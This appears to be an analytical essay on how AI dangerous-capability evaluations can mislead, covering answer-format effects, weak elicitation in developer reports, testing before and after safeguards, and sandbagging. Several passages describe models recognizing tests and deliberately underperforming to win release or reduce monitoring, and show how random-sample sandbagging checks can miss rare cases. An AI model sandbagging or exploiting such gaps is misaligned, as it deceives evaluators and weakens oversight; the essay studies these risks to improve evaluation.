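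Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on the task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half. In that case, training on the five training tasks may not correct the underperformance, and the evaluator would record a low score on the most important task.

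Redwood Research suggests looking for irregularities, such as a score well below the trend from earlier models, or failures on easy problems by a model that solves hard ones. A model that fails selectively is more likely to leave such signs, while developers will try to improve one that fails at everything. But format effects make these signs harder to interpret. For example, Haiku's JSON score would also fall below a trend line drawn from prose scores.

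Another argument is that a model can't plan to underperform. Redwood Research thought this was probably true of the models it considered, which it judged barely able to reason about such deception. That looks out of date, because *Evaluation Awareness*, by Joe O'Brien, reports that researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that leading models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

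### Anthropic's claims of inability

Developers rely on such arguments. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, weak at deception on complex tasks, and without consistent dangerous goals. It supported the claim about deception with several sabotage tests, but acknowledged, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Anthropic therefore couldn't be sure that the first condition in the list above was met.

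In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models cannot undermine tests of their own alignment, meaning their goals and conduct. The evidence it considers includes sabotage tests, exercises with specially prepared models, attempts to study the models' internal activity, and the models' limited reliability on complex tasks. Using different kinds of evidence is sensible because a poor output format is unlikely to distort all of them in the same way.

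The same report claims limited ability in both "opaque reasoning", which a model does without writing it out, and long software tasks. A low answer-only score can support the first claim, but it is very weak evidence for the second, because on a long project the model could write, use tools and try again.

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed some of these arguments in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is useful evidence about elicitation, since the public tries many prompts that evaluators don't. But quiet misuse might not show up in a few weeks, and a model could have a dangerous skill that nobody has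 yet used.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Because the model already did very well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company now relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Staff who use a model every day have an advantage over a benchmark because they see it in realistic formats and over longer projects. But the survey was small, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model, so they have an interest in the result.

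Anthropic also used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging (deliberate failure) or refusals, according to the company safety documentation quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. The commentary objects that such a check relies on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning.

Random sampling can also miss sandbagging if it is rare. Suppose 50 out of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, all on one important test. A random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 61% of the time (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), so even a checker that recognized every case it saw would often find nothing. It would be better to use more of the 1,000 checks on the tests that decide a model's safeguards.

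### Complaints about developers' reports

Stein-Perlman's more basic complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) was that developers often didn't explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to the company's high-risk threshold but hadn't crossed it, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

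The other complaint was weak elicitation. Stein-Perlman notes that models sometimes fail these tests because they lack a tool, give up early or format the answer wrongly, all of which a real user could fix. These are the main examples of scores that changed when someone tested or scored the model differently:

| Test | Developer's first figure | Later or outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from METR |
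| One set of Meta's computer-security tests | 5% | 100%, from other researchers |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72, with several attempts |

Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the error usually is. They also differ in kind. Anthropic said that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's figure rose because it gave the model credit for several attempts, which is fair if a user can recognize the best one. Meta's case is the most instructive, because its test couldn't support the conclusion that the model lacked dangerous security skills, even though Stein-Perlman thinks that conclusion was correct.

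One reader replying to Stein-Perlman asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can score well and still be of little use in practice. If so, weak elicitation matters less than Stein-Perlman suggests. But the same reader didn't understand why, in that case, Anthropic considered Opus 4 possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4. A third claimed that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown security flaws, and that evaluators who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill.

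By August 2025, a follow-up post was titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company whose case for safety rests on its safeguards has to show that they work, but no longer has to prove that the model can't do something dangerous. A low score with the safeguards in place can mean two things.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Suppose a model with safeguards refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 48%, below the 70% threshold, but it got 80% of the questions it attempted. A version without the refusals might score about 80%, if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. In that case, anyone who gets around the refusals would have a model that scores above the threshold.

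*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. Of the companies it reviewed, OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not on the finished models, and Google had reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* tested four models on chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

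| Model | Correct on chemistry questions (%) | Complied with dangerous requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75 | Below 15 |
| GPT-4o | 70–75 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | Below 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | Below 15 |

Only GPT-4o exceeds both illustrative limits, 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. o1 has about as much knowledge but usually refuses, so it looks safe to offer as an online service as long as nobody steals its parameters. Claude and Gemini look less risky because they seem to have less knowledge.

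That last judgement depends partly on the format. The chemistry questions were multiple-choice items from WMDP, while the dangerous requests were open-ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only five points below the accuracy limit, and changing the format has moved other models' scores by much more than that, in both directions. Testing a model before adding safeguards keeps refusals from affecting the score, but it doesn't correct any error caused by the format.

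### When a model notices the test

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the 186-page report because the company disclosed a lot it could have withheld, some of it alarming.

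In its 2026 report, Anthropic says its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that its ways of measuring this recognition, called evaluation awareness, are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do worse on it, either because someone told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

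The answer format could reveal to a model that it is being tested. Few people ask a chatbot for a single letter from A to D, or for a JSON object with one field, so a model might learn to associate such requests with tests. This is a guess, but if it is right, an artificial format can weaken the argument that a model lacks an ability in two ways, by making the task harder and by making it easier for the model to fail deliberately.

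Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real internal work and running them on realistic systems. That should also make the formats more like those in actual use. According to Kumari, the company doesn't want to depend on realism alone and will keep using other evidence, such as monitoring models after deployment.

### When a format flatters a model

A format can hide a danger, but it can also make a model look better than it will be in use. Suppose a hospital needs a model that gets at least 70% of its dosage calculations right when entering each result in a long JSON form. If a model scored 89% in prose and 53% in the form, a developer who advertised its best elicited score would be selling the hospital a model that doesn't meet its requirement.

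Tests of safe behavior have the same problem. In Gringras's tests of whether models agree with opinionated users, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers to 75% of open-ended questions but 42% of multiple-choice ones. If a company required a score of 70% before using the model as an agent, it would approve the model based on the open-ended questions, even for work that involves choosing from a menu of actions. For that work, the multiple-choice score may be the better guide.

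The direction of the decision therefore determines which end of the profile to use:

- for a dangerous skill, the highest score in any format within an attacker's reach
- for a skill or safeguard that people rely on, the lowest score in any format that the product will use

The same ability can fall under both rules. Skill at finding security flaws is dangerous if criminals can use the model, but a company needs that skill in a model that checks its software. If a model scores 89% in prose and 53% in JSON, its developer should treat it as able to help criminals but unproven for a checking system that requires JSON.

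The lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance, so a developer that wants to reject a model or redesign a product because of the score in the worst format should first repeat that format on new questions.
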